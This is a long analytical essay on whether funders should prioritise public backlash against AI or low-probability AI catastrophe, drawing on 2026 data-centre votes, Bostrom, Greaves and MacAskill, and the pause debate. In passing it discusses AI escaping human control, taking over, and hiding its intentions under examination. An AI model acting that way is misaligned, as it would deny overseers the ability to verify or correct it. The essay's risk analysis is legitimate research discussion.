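# Public Backlash Against AI and Low-Probability Catastrophe: How to Weigh Them When Setting Priorities

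## What is being weighed, and three ways a backlash can count

People who work to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence have limited money and time, and they disagree about how to use them. The field's central worry has long been that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control and cause irreversible harm, including human extinction. More recently, public hostility to AI has become a prominent issue too. Much of the public dislikes AI, above all in the United States, and by November 2026 that dislike had led to protests, election campaigns and local laws. Some people regard the hostility itself as a danger because it could keep useful technology from those it would help. Others think the public has a point, or hope that its anger will make AI safer. Deciding how much weight to give this backlash means asking where the next unit of money or work would do the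 most good.

A foundation with $10 million to give could pay researchers to work on keeping advanced AI under human control, for instance by developing tests of whether a system behaves the same way when nobody is checking it. Or it could pay for work to keep a hostile public from blocking useful AI, such as helping hospitals show patients how well a diagnostic tool performs, or campaigning against a badly drafted ban. Both kinds of work already have funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for work on AI risk, puts the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, at $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. The totals for all the funders in its table are roughly $550 million and $1.8 billion, though many of the figures are guesses and some of the money is counted twice. Work against the backlash has richer backers. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026)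 describes technology executives paying for advertisements to change the public's mind about data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI runs.

### What the words mean

Backlash means broad public hostility to AI, expressed in opinion, protest, refusal to use it, or law. The term does not imply that the hostility is mistaken. An overreaction is a restriction or refusal that does more harm than it prevents, so calling something an overreaction requires an argument.

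In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, prohibited data centres above 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. This was clearly a backlash, but it is much less clear whether it was an overreaction. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohioans elsewhere in the state explained such votes by citing rising electricity bills first, then noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce replies that communities will lose out, and its research foundation counts $40 billion of data-centre investment in the state through 2030. That figure includes money companies have already spent, and investment is not the same as income for nearby residents. If a data centre that Trenton refuses is built in the next county instead, Ohio loses little, but the ban also does little for electricity bills, because the centre strains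 the same grid wherever in the state it is built. The ban's costs and benefits are both smaller than they first appear, and someone would have to estimate each to judge whether the ban was an overreaction.

Most restrictions so far are of this local kind. Voters in ten states decided on 45 data centre measures that month, ranging from outright bans to rules requiring officials to win public approval first, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Some were moratoriums, which legally halt an activity, with or without an end date. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the vote, as Rogelberg reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

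An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. A war or pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered.

The usual way to compare a certain benefit with a larger but unlikely one is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant would certainly save 40 lives. Another of the same size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 lives, so it ranks higher, even though it will almost certainly save no one. If the chance were 1 in 4,000, its expected value would be 25 lives and the certain grant would rank higher. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances for a kind of disaster that has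 never happened, and much of the disagreement over priorities is about what to do when the ranking depends on such a number.

The relevant probability is the chance that the grant averts the disaster, which can be far smaller than the chance of the disaster. If no amount of research could change a 10% risk of catastrophe, that risk adds nothing to the case for funding research. Research that could halve a 1% risk would reduce it by half a percentage point, which is a great deal if the loss is large enough.

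### Why the size of a problem does not settle the matter

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has tried to make such comparisons orderly. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra dollar does is the product of three quantities:

good done per dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per dollar)

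The first term is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. It is the fraction of the problem that would go away if direct effort doubled. The third is neglectedness, which is high when few people are already working on the problem, because a million dollars is a large proportional increase for a tiny field and a negligible one for a huge field. When the three terms are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel.

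A hypothetical example shows how extra money can do more good on a smaller problem. Solving a large problem would do 1,000,000 units of good. It already receives $1 billion a year, and doubling that would solve 1% of it. An extra $1 million would then raise spending by 0.1%, solve about 0.001% of the problem and do about 10 units of good. Solving a small problem would do only 50,000 units of good, but it receives $10 million a year, and doubling that would solve 10% of it. The same $1 million would raise spending there by 10%, solve about 1% of the problem and do about 500 units of good. The extra money does fifty times as much good on the small problem, even though that problem is a twentieth the size. Such gaps usually come from diminishing returns, because people fund the best opportunities first and later money goes to less effective ones.

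So a funder can consistently believe that an AI catastrophe would be incomparably worse than any backlash and still give the $10 million to work on the backlash. A funder can also believe that the backlash is the bigger problem and give the money to work on preventing catastrophe. Wide newspaper coverage of the backlash is some evidence that it is large, but not that another dollar would shrink it.

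The record of 2026 is suggestive on that last point. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, put $50.7 million into that year's congressional primaries. OpenAI's president and investors funded one network; the other, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, favours tighter rules. A single New York primary accounted for $21.3 million. As the public turned against AI, both networks cut back, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular the technology was. This is weak evidence that work against the backlash is intractable, because trying to buy elections is different from calming the public, and $50 million is not much by the standards of American politics. It does suggest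 that such work is not short of money.

The framework has weaknesses that affect this comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to outscore a broad one, so "stop hospitals from refusing a proven diagnostic tool" will look better than "prevent an AI catastrophe" partly because it is narrower. Neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. A lot of effort is also indirect. Whatever philanthropists do, companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to win the public over, and some commercial reason to keep their systems under control. 80,000 Hours doesn't count such effort when it assesses neglectedness. It expects the effort to show up as lower solvability instead, because the companies will already have tried the obvious things.

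### Three places where a backlash enters the sum

People who argue over whether a backlash matters are often arguing about different effects of it. There are three, and they need separate estimates.

The plainest way a backlash can count is by causing direct harm. Suppose AI could bring a new drug to patients two years sooner, but a law keeps laboratories from using the AI. Some people the drug would have saved die in those two years. Lost income and working tools that go unused are also direct harms. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) notes that distrust slows the adoption of a technology even without a law, and also feeds demands for regulation. At the national level, Lissner (2026) warned in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* that public anger could derail the country's AI ambitions, and called for policy that is "responsible rather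 than reactionary".

The sum should include only the net harm. If the law that delayed the drug also stopped a faulty system from poisoning patients, the lives it saved should be subtracted from the deaths the delay caused. If it saved more lives than that, the backlash did good. Direct harm is also mostly reversible. A town can repeal its ban, and later patients can get the drug, although nothing can be done for those who died waiting.

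Anyone who compares such losses, such as a delayed medicine, with a change in the risk of human extinction is using an exchange rate, even if it is unstated. 80,000 Hours has published one. In its scoring table, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01% scores the same as raising the world's output by $1 trillion a year. The rate reflects a longtermist view, in which effects on the far future matter greatly or most, and 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs extremely uncertain. Someone who counts only people now alive would set a different rate.

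A backlash could also be an existential catastrophe in itself if it permanently stopped advanced AI and most of the future's potential value depended on advanced AI. Both conditions are hard to meet. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* mentions a 180-day moratorium in Maine, which is nowhere near meeting them. Neither is a permanent ban in one state while other states and countries carry on. Even an indefinite pause, a halt to advanced AI development with no fixed end date, need not be permanent.

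Whether a backlash counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the definition of the term, which philosophers have not settled. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the options, which include defining it as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. The two definitions would disagree about a worldwide ban on AI that a later generation could lift but very probably won't. The ban would be only a long delay under the first definition, because humanity could still reach the good future, but a catastrophe under the second, because the low chance of reaching it would drastically reduce the future's expected value.

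People also disagree here on ethical grounds. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes extinction risks from what it calls stagnation risks, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects for desirable development. It argues that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, while the priority stagnation deserves depends more on which view one holds. The reason is that extinction would kill everyone now alive, whereas a permanent halt to AI would deprive them of whatever AI would have brought in their lifetimes, and the rest of the loss would fall on people who do not yet exist.

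A backlash can also raise or lower the odds of an AI catastrophe. Hostility might lower them by giving politicians a reason to regulate. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million in the 2026 midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation, then began a $1.1 million study of how to talk to voters about the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about concrete concerns instead. If this is right, anger about jobs and household bills could build enough support to pass safety rules, which fear of extinction could not.

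Public anger could also be misdirected. Voters may block a local data centre but leave the training of the most dangerous systems untouched, or push that training abroad to places with weaker rules. Talking Points Memo notes that days after the midterms, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. The threat would have little point unless companies might do so.

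One event can have all three effects. An indefinite pause on advanced AI would delay medicines, which is a direct harm. It would also have some chance of becoming permanent, and it would give researchers more time to learn how to keep such systems under control. The first two effects are bad, the third is good, and their sizes differ greatly, so we can't tell whether the backlash is bad overall without estimating each one. A grant to reduce public hostility acts on all three effects, so it would also reduce the extra time for research, which the funder would rather keep.

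### Time and likelihood are separate questions

People often describe the choice as one between near-term harm and low-probability catastrophe, which conflates how soon a harm would occur with how likely it is. For example, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants on how people see AI's dangers. They set out to examine two common viewpoints, one focused on immediate concerns, such as disinformation, and the other on "theoretical long-term risks" to humanity's survival.

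How likely a harm is and how soon it would come are separate questions, for both backlash and catastrophe. A patient's refusal of an AI diagnosis next month is near and likely, but a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, also a form of backlash, is improbable and perhaps decades off. An AI catastrophe might be improbable but, if it happens, happen within a few years. Probability enters an expected-value calculation directly, while a harm's date does so only for someone who holds that later harms count for less. Dates matter mostly for practical reasons. A funder can postpone work on a distant problem but may not be able to postpone work on rules that legislators will write this winter.

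Many researchers reject the word "improbable" for AI catastrophe. In a September 2026 survey of experts, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control. This figure comes second-hand from *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب*, a column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

### Four positions

Those who put catastrophe first hold that an irreversible loss of everything outweighs nearly any recoverable harm, even if it is unlikely. For them, a backlash matters mainly because it changes the odds of catastrophe. Others apply the same reasoning to the backlash itself, fearing that a public that stops advanced AI for good would lose most of the future's potential value. A different camp refuses to rank small, unmeasurable probabilities above likely harms. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is close to this view in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which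 takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, gets outsized attention when existing models already need governing. Some also deny that public opposition is a harm to prevent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem* grants that certain objections, such as the one about water, are poorly founded, but maintains that people understand the trade-offs and are telling the industry which ones they will accept.

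## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Someone who puts catastrophic risk first can accept most criticisms of the backlash. Patients may die waiting for medicines that a hostile legislature held up, investment may go elsewhere, and some of the fears behind the backlash may turn out to be baseless. But a society can survive these mistakes and do better later, while extinction would end its future. On this view, that loss is so great that a very small change in the odds of extinction outweighs a large but temporary harm.

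The classic version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts out, oddly, as an argument for haste.

### From haste to safety

Bostrom begins by estimating how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, or 3 billion seconds, each second of delay in settling those stars means more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom doesn't put much trust in either figure, but his argument requires only that they be huge.

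So far this looks like a reason to build advanced technology as fast as possible. But civilisation might also never reach the stars at all, and that would cost far more than arriving late. Suppose the good future would last T years and each year of it would be worth v. A delay of d years loses d × v. Raising the probability of getting that future by Δp gains Δp × T × v. The two are equal when

d = Δp × T

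If T is one billion years and Δp is one percentage point, then d is 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom puts the answer at "over 10 million years". Any delay people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades.

v cancels out of this comparison because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. The result depends on how long the future lasts, not on whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or vastly more.

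Suppose a backlash delays advanced AI by ten years, and everything else humanity might ever achieve is delayed by ten years too. The second assumption is generous to those who worry about delay. Losing ten years out of a billion is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, or a millionth of a percentage point. A funder who cut that risk by two millionths of a percentage point would therefore do twice as much good as one who prevented the whole delay for certain.

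Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". His rule of thumb for such choices, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He started from the loss caused by delay, which he called *astronomical waste*, but writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term.

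### What the money would buy

Bostrom's comparison doesn't address whether anyone can reduce the risk, or how much that would cost. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to fill that gap in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do the most good for the far future, and that most of the good these options do will happen then. They define the far future as everything more than about a century from now.

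"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses malaria bednets as its benchmark for doing good in the present. They save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper then estimates what $100 would do against three risks of extinction or similar catastrophe, using three guesses about how many people (or other beings that matter as much) the future holds. The smallest guess, 10¹⁴, assumes about 10 billion people a century for a million years, all living on Earth.

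| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the first two columns, everything beats bednets. In the last, which takes a modest view of the future, only the AI work does, by a factor of 4,000. But the AI row has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures rest on telescope surveys and known costs, while Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below what experts usually say, and judge that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth. Multiplying the two gives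 a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion. The AI result in the last column therefore depends on a judgement nobody can check.

If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, a $10 million grant cuts it by a hundredth of that, or one in 10 million. By Bostrom's formula, with a billion-year future, a competing grant to calm the public would have to prevent 100 years of delay to match it.

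That comparison is probably too favourable to safety work, because the field has grown. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, its main funder was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk. The figure for that funder, now called Coefficient Giving, is about $1 billion for 2026. If we crudely assume that a dollar now does a thirtieth as much, the safety grant would be worth a little over three years of delay, and the rival grant would need about a one in three chance of preventing a ten-year delay to match it. Those odds are no longer absurd, but they are still far better than a $10 million campaign could expect, given how little the super PACs achieved with five times as much money.

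Greaves and MacAskill concede that neglectedness is crucial to their argument and that they aren't sure it would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to such work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

### Why it matters that a law can be repealed

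The calculation treats a backlash as a delay, which assumes that it ends. Defenders assume this because most of what people do now makes no predictable difference in a thousand years, as later events swamp it. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", conditions that the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. An action that changes the odds of entering such a state keeps its effect for as long as the state lasts.

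An ordinary law, by contrast, can be reversed. A legislature that bans AI diagnosis can lift the ban after an election, or after a neighbouring state has used the tool with good results for patients, and the loss then stops growing.

Reversibility also affects whether a society can use what it learns from its mistakes. A society that restricts AI too much can compare itself with places that didn't, see what benefits it missed, and change course. If it restricts AI too little and permanently loses control, it may discover the mistake but be unable to correct it. Even someone who is quite unsure about the size of the risk therefore has a reason to prefer too much restriction to too little, provided the lost benefits aren't too large.

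The argument depends on people actually repealing the law, not just being able to. A ban can outlast the evidence for it if the people it harms never learn what they missed, and some writers fear that a ban on advanced AI might never be lifted. This is unlikely to happen with the town votes and 180-day moratoriums of 2026.

### Does the work change the odds?

A high risk justifies spending money only if the spending lowers it. Bostrom says that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of reaching the long future outweighs any effect on when it begins. But nobody can observe an effect that small. If a research grant cuts the risk by one in 10 million, no experiment will distinguish it from a grant that does nothing, or from one that raises the risk by the same amount because its results help companies build dangerous systems sooner. The funder has to rely on an explanation of how the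 research would help, and these explanations vary a great deal in quality.

If tiny changes in the odds of catastrophe matter more than years of delay, they also matter when a backlash causes them. People who cite this argument against worrying about the backlash don't always recognize that. Suppose public anger leads to a law that delays AI by ten years and also changes the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. If the future could last a billion years, that change matters a thousand times as much as the delay, whether it raises or lowers the risk. The argument is therefore a reason to judge a backlash almost entirely by its effect on the risk of catastrophe, rather than to ignore it.

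### Is there a long future to save?

Saving humanity from one danger secures a billion years only if nothing else destroys it soon afterwards. In a comment on Hutchinson's (2026) forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Ben Millwood points out that preventing extinction only delays it unless the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low. The philosopher David Thorstad has built a formal model of the same problem.

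How much this matters follows from Bostrom's formula, with shorter futures in place of the billion years.

| Average length of the future if this danger passes | Delay as bad as one percentage point of risk | Added risk as bad as a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.1 percentage points |
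| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 percentage point |

The bottom row is plausible. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it would last about a thousand years on average. A ten-year delay would then be as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in extinction risk, so a serious backlash would matter a great deal.

Defenders have two answers. One is that the danger will fall, most likely because people will settle other planets and no single disaster will reach everyone. The other is that the average length of the future is what counts, and a small chance of a very long future raises it enormously. Someone who is 99% sure that humanity has only a thousand years left, but gives a 1% chance to a billion years, should use an average of about 10 million years. A ten-year delay is then as bad as a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk. To avoid this conclusion, a sceptic has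 to be extremely confident that no long future is coming, and it's hard to see what could justify that confidence. But this second answer makes the case depend on an unlikely outcome of enormous value, and critics call that kind of reasoning fanatical.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

The argument also needs future people to count as much as present ones, and it depends on this premise more than any other. Bostrom himself considered the case in which extinction matters only because it would kill the roughly six billion people alive when he was writing and cost each of them about 40 years of life. He thought that would be a terrible disaster, but one on the same broad scale as world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important without dominating everything else.

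He adds that if new technology might let people now alive live far longer, they have much more to lose both from extinction and from waiting, since some will die of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance speed against safety.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is the most anyone could hope for. A ten-year delay would then mean 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of everyone alive. If we count only the lives of people alive today, that is as bad as adding 7.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If AI would save only a million people a year, the delay would be as bad as adding an eighth of a percentage point. Both figures are more than 100,000 times the millionth of a percentage point in Bostrom's main calculation.

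One reply is that it is arbitrary to care less about people because of when they live. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, takes as a premise that an event's moral importance does not depend on its date. This is persuasive about people who will exist anyway. If someone buries poison that leaks in 200 years, the harm is not excused because the victims were born later. But the premise doesn't settle the case of extinction, because future people who are never born cannot be victims. A person can reject all discounting for time and still think that failing to create a happy life wrongs no one.

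A better reply draws on Greaves and MacAskill's point that many AI catastrophes would not leave the future empty. A superintelligence that took control, or a dictator who used one to make his rule permanent, might fill the galaxy with people or conscious machines. A vast population would exist either way, and our choices would affect how well its members lived. One can care about that without believing that creating people is good in itself. This seems to me the strongest answer for anyone who is neutral about adding people but wants whoever does exist to live well. It does not answer the strictest existing-people view, for a reason Bostrom gives in a footnote. Almost anything we do changes who is later born, so the bad future would contain different individuals from the good one, and none of them would be worse off than they would otherwise have been.

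Defenders can also argue from the size of the risk without counting future people. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, a $10 million safety grant would save an expected 800 people now alive, compared with 2,500 if the money went to bednets. But the median researcher in the survey Okaz cited put the chance of losing control of AI at 10%. If every such case killed everyone, and the grant still averted the same share of cases, it would save an expected 80,000 people now alive, about thirty times as many as bednets. Funding has grown thirtyfold since 2021, which could erase that advantage, so the choice is close on this accounting and depends on details. Even so, people who think an AI catastrophe is likely can put it near the top of their priorities without any view about the far future.

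### From extinction to lock-in

Hutchinson reports that many longtermists who spent years trying to prevent extinction now worry more about outcomes that humanity would survive, above all a small group using AI to seize lasting power. One reason she gives is that AI systems have turned out to understand human wishes better than many people expected, which makes an AI with wholly alien goals look less likely. Another is that progress has been fast but not sudden, so ambitious people have time to see what control of AI would give them, while governments may not have time to stop them. A third is that the American government respects the separation of powers less than it did. She also suspects that the change is partly due to fashion and partly to a wish to win allies who find extinction far-fetched.

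MacAskill, replying to her, put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%. He put the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%, though lower if the effect has to be predictable. He thinks an AI that took over would probably leave some humans alive and would settle space itself. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. MacAskill's figures are one person's guesses, but they show how a smaller, more likely loss could matter as much as extinction, since a 1% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing 2%.

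*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, uses a hypothetical example to argue against maxipok. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without that government is worth V, barring extinction, then refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95V. Maxipok still recommends accepting, because only the 1% extinction risk counts under that rule.

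The rule would be safe if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, with little in between. Bostrom has suggested that good civilisations would tend to converge on the best path, which would produce that split. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, and that different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently, which would leave the total value anywhere between worthless and ideal. The dictator example seems to me enough to show that we can't dismiss the in-between futures.

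The contrast between a law, which people can repeal, and extinction, which they can't reverse, is weaker if AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because some political decisions would then be irreversible too. A moratorium that ends after ten years would still matter very little to the long-term future. But if public anger led a government to take control of all advanced AI, and its leader then used that AI to stay in power permanently, the backlash would have made the long-term future worse without killing anyone. A funder who considered only extinction would have missed that risk.

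## The case that a backlash could itself close off the future

A frightened public might hand control of AI to a ruler who never gives it up. More simply, a backlash could damage the long-term future if people stopped the development of advanced AI and never let it start again. That would be a loss on the scale of extinction if most of what humanity might achieve depends on superintelligence. Bostrom, who supplied much of the case for putting the prevention of extinction first, is also the best-known person to have raised this worry.

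Bostrom, who supplied much of the case for putting extinction first, is also the best-known person to have raised this worry.

### A warning that many readers took for a retraction

In a November 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said that never developing advanced AI would be tragic, because he thinks every path to a really great future leads through it. He had begun to worry slightly that society, having neglected the risks for decades, might come to fear them so much that it ended in a "permafrost" in which nobody ever built the technology. He thought this "still seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview at length in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.

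He was partly extrapolating. Public and policymakers' attitudes had shifted a great deal in a year, and he thought a few more years of the same would lead to something like a permanent ban. That is thin evidence, since one year's change is a poor guide to where opinion will settle. He also described how a ban might last. AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared to say anything good about it, and existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship could then entrench that opinion and help keep stronger AI banned.

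Another reason he feared a very long delay was that other dangerous technologies might arrive first. Suppose synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it comes first and makes the other two safe, the total risk is 10%. Bostrom added that this calculation leaves out the time people need to prepare for AI, which can reverse the result. If waiting cut AI's risk from 25% to 5%, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, compared with 75% if AI came first. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that settlements away from Earth would also protect humanity from pandemics and runaway nanotechnology, so AI should get credit only for the protection it adds.

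Bostrom wanted concern about AI to rise a little further and then stop, and he wasn't confident that it would stop. Many people took the interview as a recantation. Jordan Chase-Young, who posted a transcript of this part on social media, announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk, and The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called it an about-face. Bostrom did say yes when the interviewer asked whether he regretted the focus on risk, and he said there was less need now to add to people's concern. But he also put the ideal level of concern at "slightly greater than what we currently have", and said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised. Mowshowitz points out that roughly the first four-fifths of the conversation was almost entirely about the dangers.

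By 2026 Bostrom was arguing more openly for building superintelligence, though he still thought it dangerous. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he described himself to *Wired* as a "fretful optimist". He also answered the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, as everyone always has. In a summer interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he said that researchers were far from solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, and that the risk remained considerable.

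### How a halt could fail to end

Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause in 2023, put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%. He counted any legal restriction that has no fixed expiry date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. If governments stopped such systems in 2030 and later politicians allowed them in 2045, that would count as an indefinite pause. Barnett thought a halt lasting for centuries, until some other disaster ended civilisation, was worth mentioning but not particularly plausible.

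He saw three ways an indefinite pause could come about. Legislatures could ban the technology, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a halt they had meant to be short, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or regulators could tighten the rules until the technology was practically impossible to build, though still legal.

His more distinctive argument was about why nobody would lift the halt. Many researchers fear that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law lets development resume only once companies prove their systems safe, and nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding something, the condition might go unmet for decades. Meanwhile chips and methods would keep improving, so each year companies would make a bigger jump in capability once they were free to use them, and ending the halt would look more dangerous.

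Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes another mechanism. A body with power over AI could postpone the launch each time the date came round, like a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. This needn't be inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always healthy and decades from old age, each new group has its own sound reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably break the pattern, unless one actor or an international body controlled the timing.

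A halt could last for centuries without being permanent. Suppose each 25-year generation had only a 10% chance of lifting the ban. The ban would then last 250 years on average, with about a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a future lasting a billion years, a 250-year delay would be no worse than adding 0.000025 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

Events during those 250 years could matter far more than the delay itself. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and AI would have removed them, the ban would add about a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is ten thousand times as bad as the delay. A longtermist who fears a backlash should therefore worry about whether anything could make a ban permanent and whether something else would destroy humanity while the ban lasted.

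### What it would take to enforce one

Barnett doubted that ordinary governments could hold a ban for more than a few decades, and concluded that a lasting halt would plausibly need a global police state. Countries can't even agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder with time. In 2023 a training run of the size he thought might eventually produce human-level AI cost roughly $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if an international ban made chips ten times more expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms lower the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas, which a government could stop only by policing what researchers say to each other.

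Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, objected that a global halt would very probably fail, and that if it succeeded, the chance of tyranny would be somewhere around 30 to 40%. She put the risk of catastrophe from badly aligned AI at only 1 or 2%. On those figures, a successful halt would create a much larger risk than it removed, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too. But this comparison depends on her estimate of AI risk, and someone who thought AI had an even chance of killing everyone could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the halt.

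Her two points also weaken each other as reasons not to try. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded, an attempt would add 1.5 to 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. That is still a lot, but even by her own figures it is no longer clearly more than the risk from AI. Failed attempts would do other kinds of harm, which she also expected to be bad.

Critics answered that countries have mostly contained nuclear weapons through a treaty with inspections, without a world government, and Belrose conceded that AI might be contained the same way. The critics also argued that most countries would rather let a ban lapse than submit to a totalitarian regime to keep it.

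Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, goes further and thinks ordinary regulation could stop advanced AI. Only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, so regulators would have few places to inspect. If the industry shrank, investors and talented people would leave for other fields, and the steady fall in costs that Barnett projected would slow. Heninger also doubts that a police state would outlast a gentler arrangement. An institution survives for centuries when each generation is convinced it is worth keeping, and a police state won't last if even its elite stop believing in it.

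If Heninger is right, a ban requires less tyranny but might last longer. Mowshowitz complains of "whiplash" from hearing first that nobody can stop AI and then that society might stop it too easily. Neither claim is absurd, but the same argument cannot rely fully on both. The permafrost that Bostrom fears requires governments that can keep a ban in place for centuries, whether by force or because people come to like it.

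### Would a world without advanced AI be so bad?

Heninger also disagrees about what life under a ban would be like. The writer Scott Alexander had estimated a more than 50% chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or sliding towards the condition of Venezuela within a century. Heninger grants that weak defences against pandemics, slow growth and threats to freedom are real problems, but doesn't think they add up to anything near 50%. He also notes that Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was about 20%, which seems a large risk to take to avoid these problems.

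To explain why people overestimate the disaster, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would open no newly planned nuclear power station until 2023. The listener might guess that a war or an economic collapse was the cause. The actual cause was that regulators made new stations uneconomic, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though perhaps more slowly than it would have otherwise. Heninger expects a ban on advanced AI to look similar. People would keep making progress in other fields, including fusion power and space settlement, which he says wouldn't need advanced AI.

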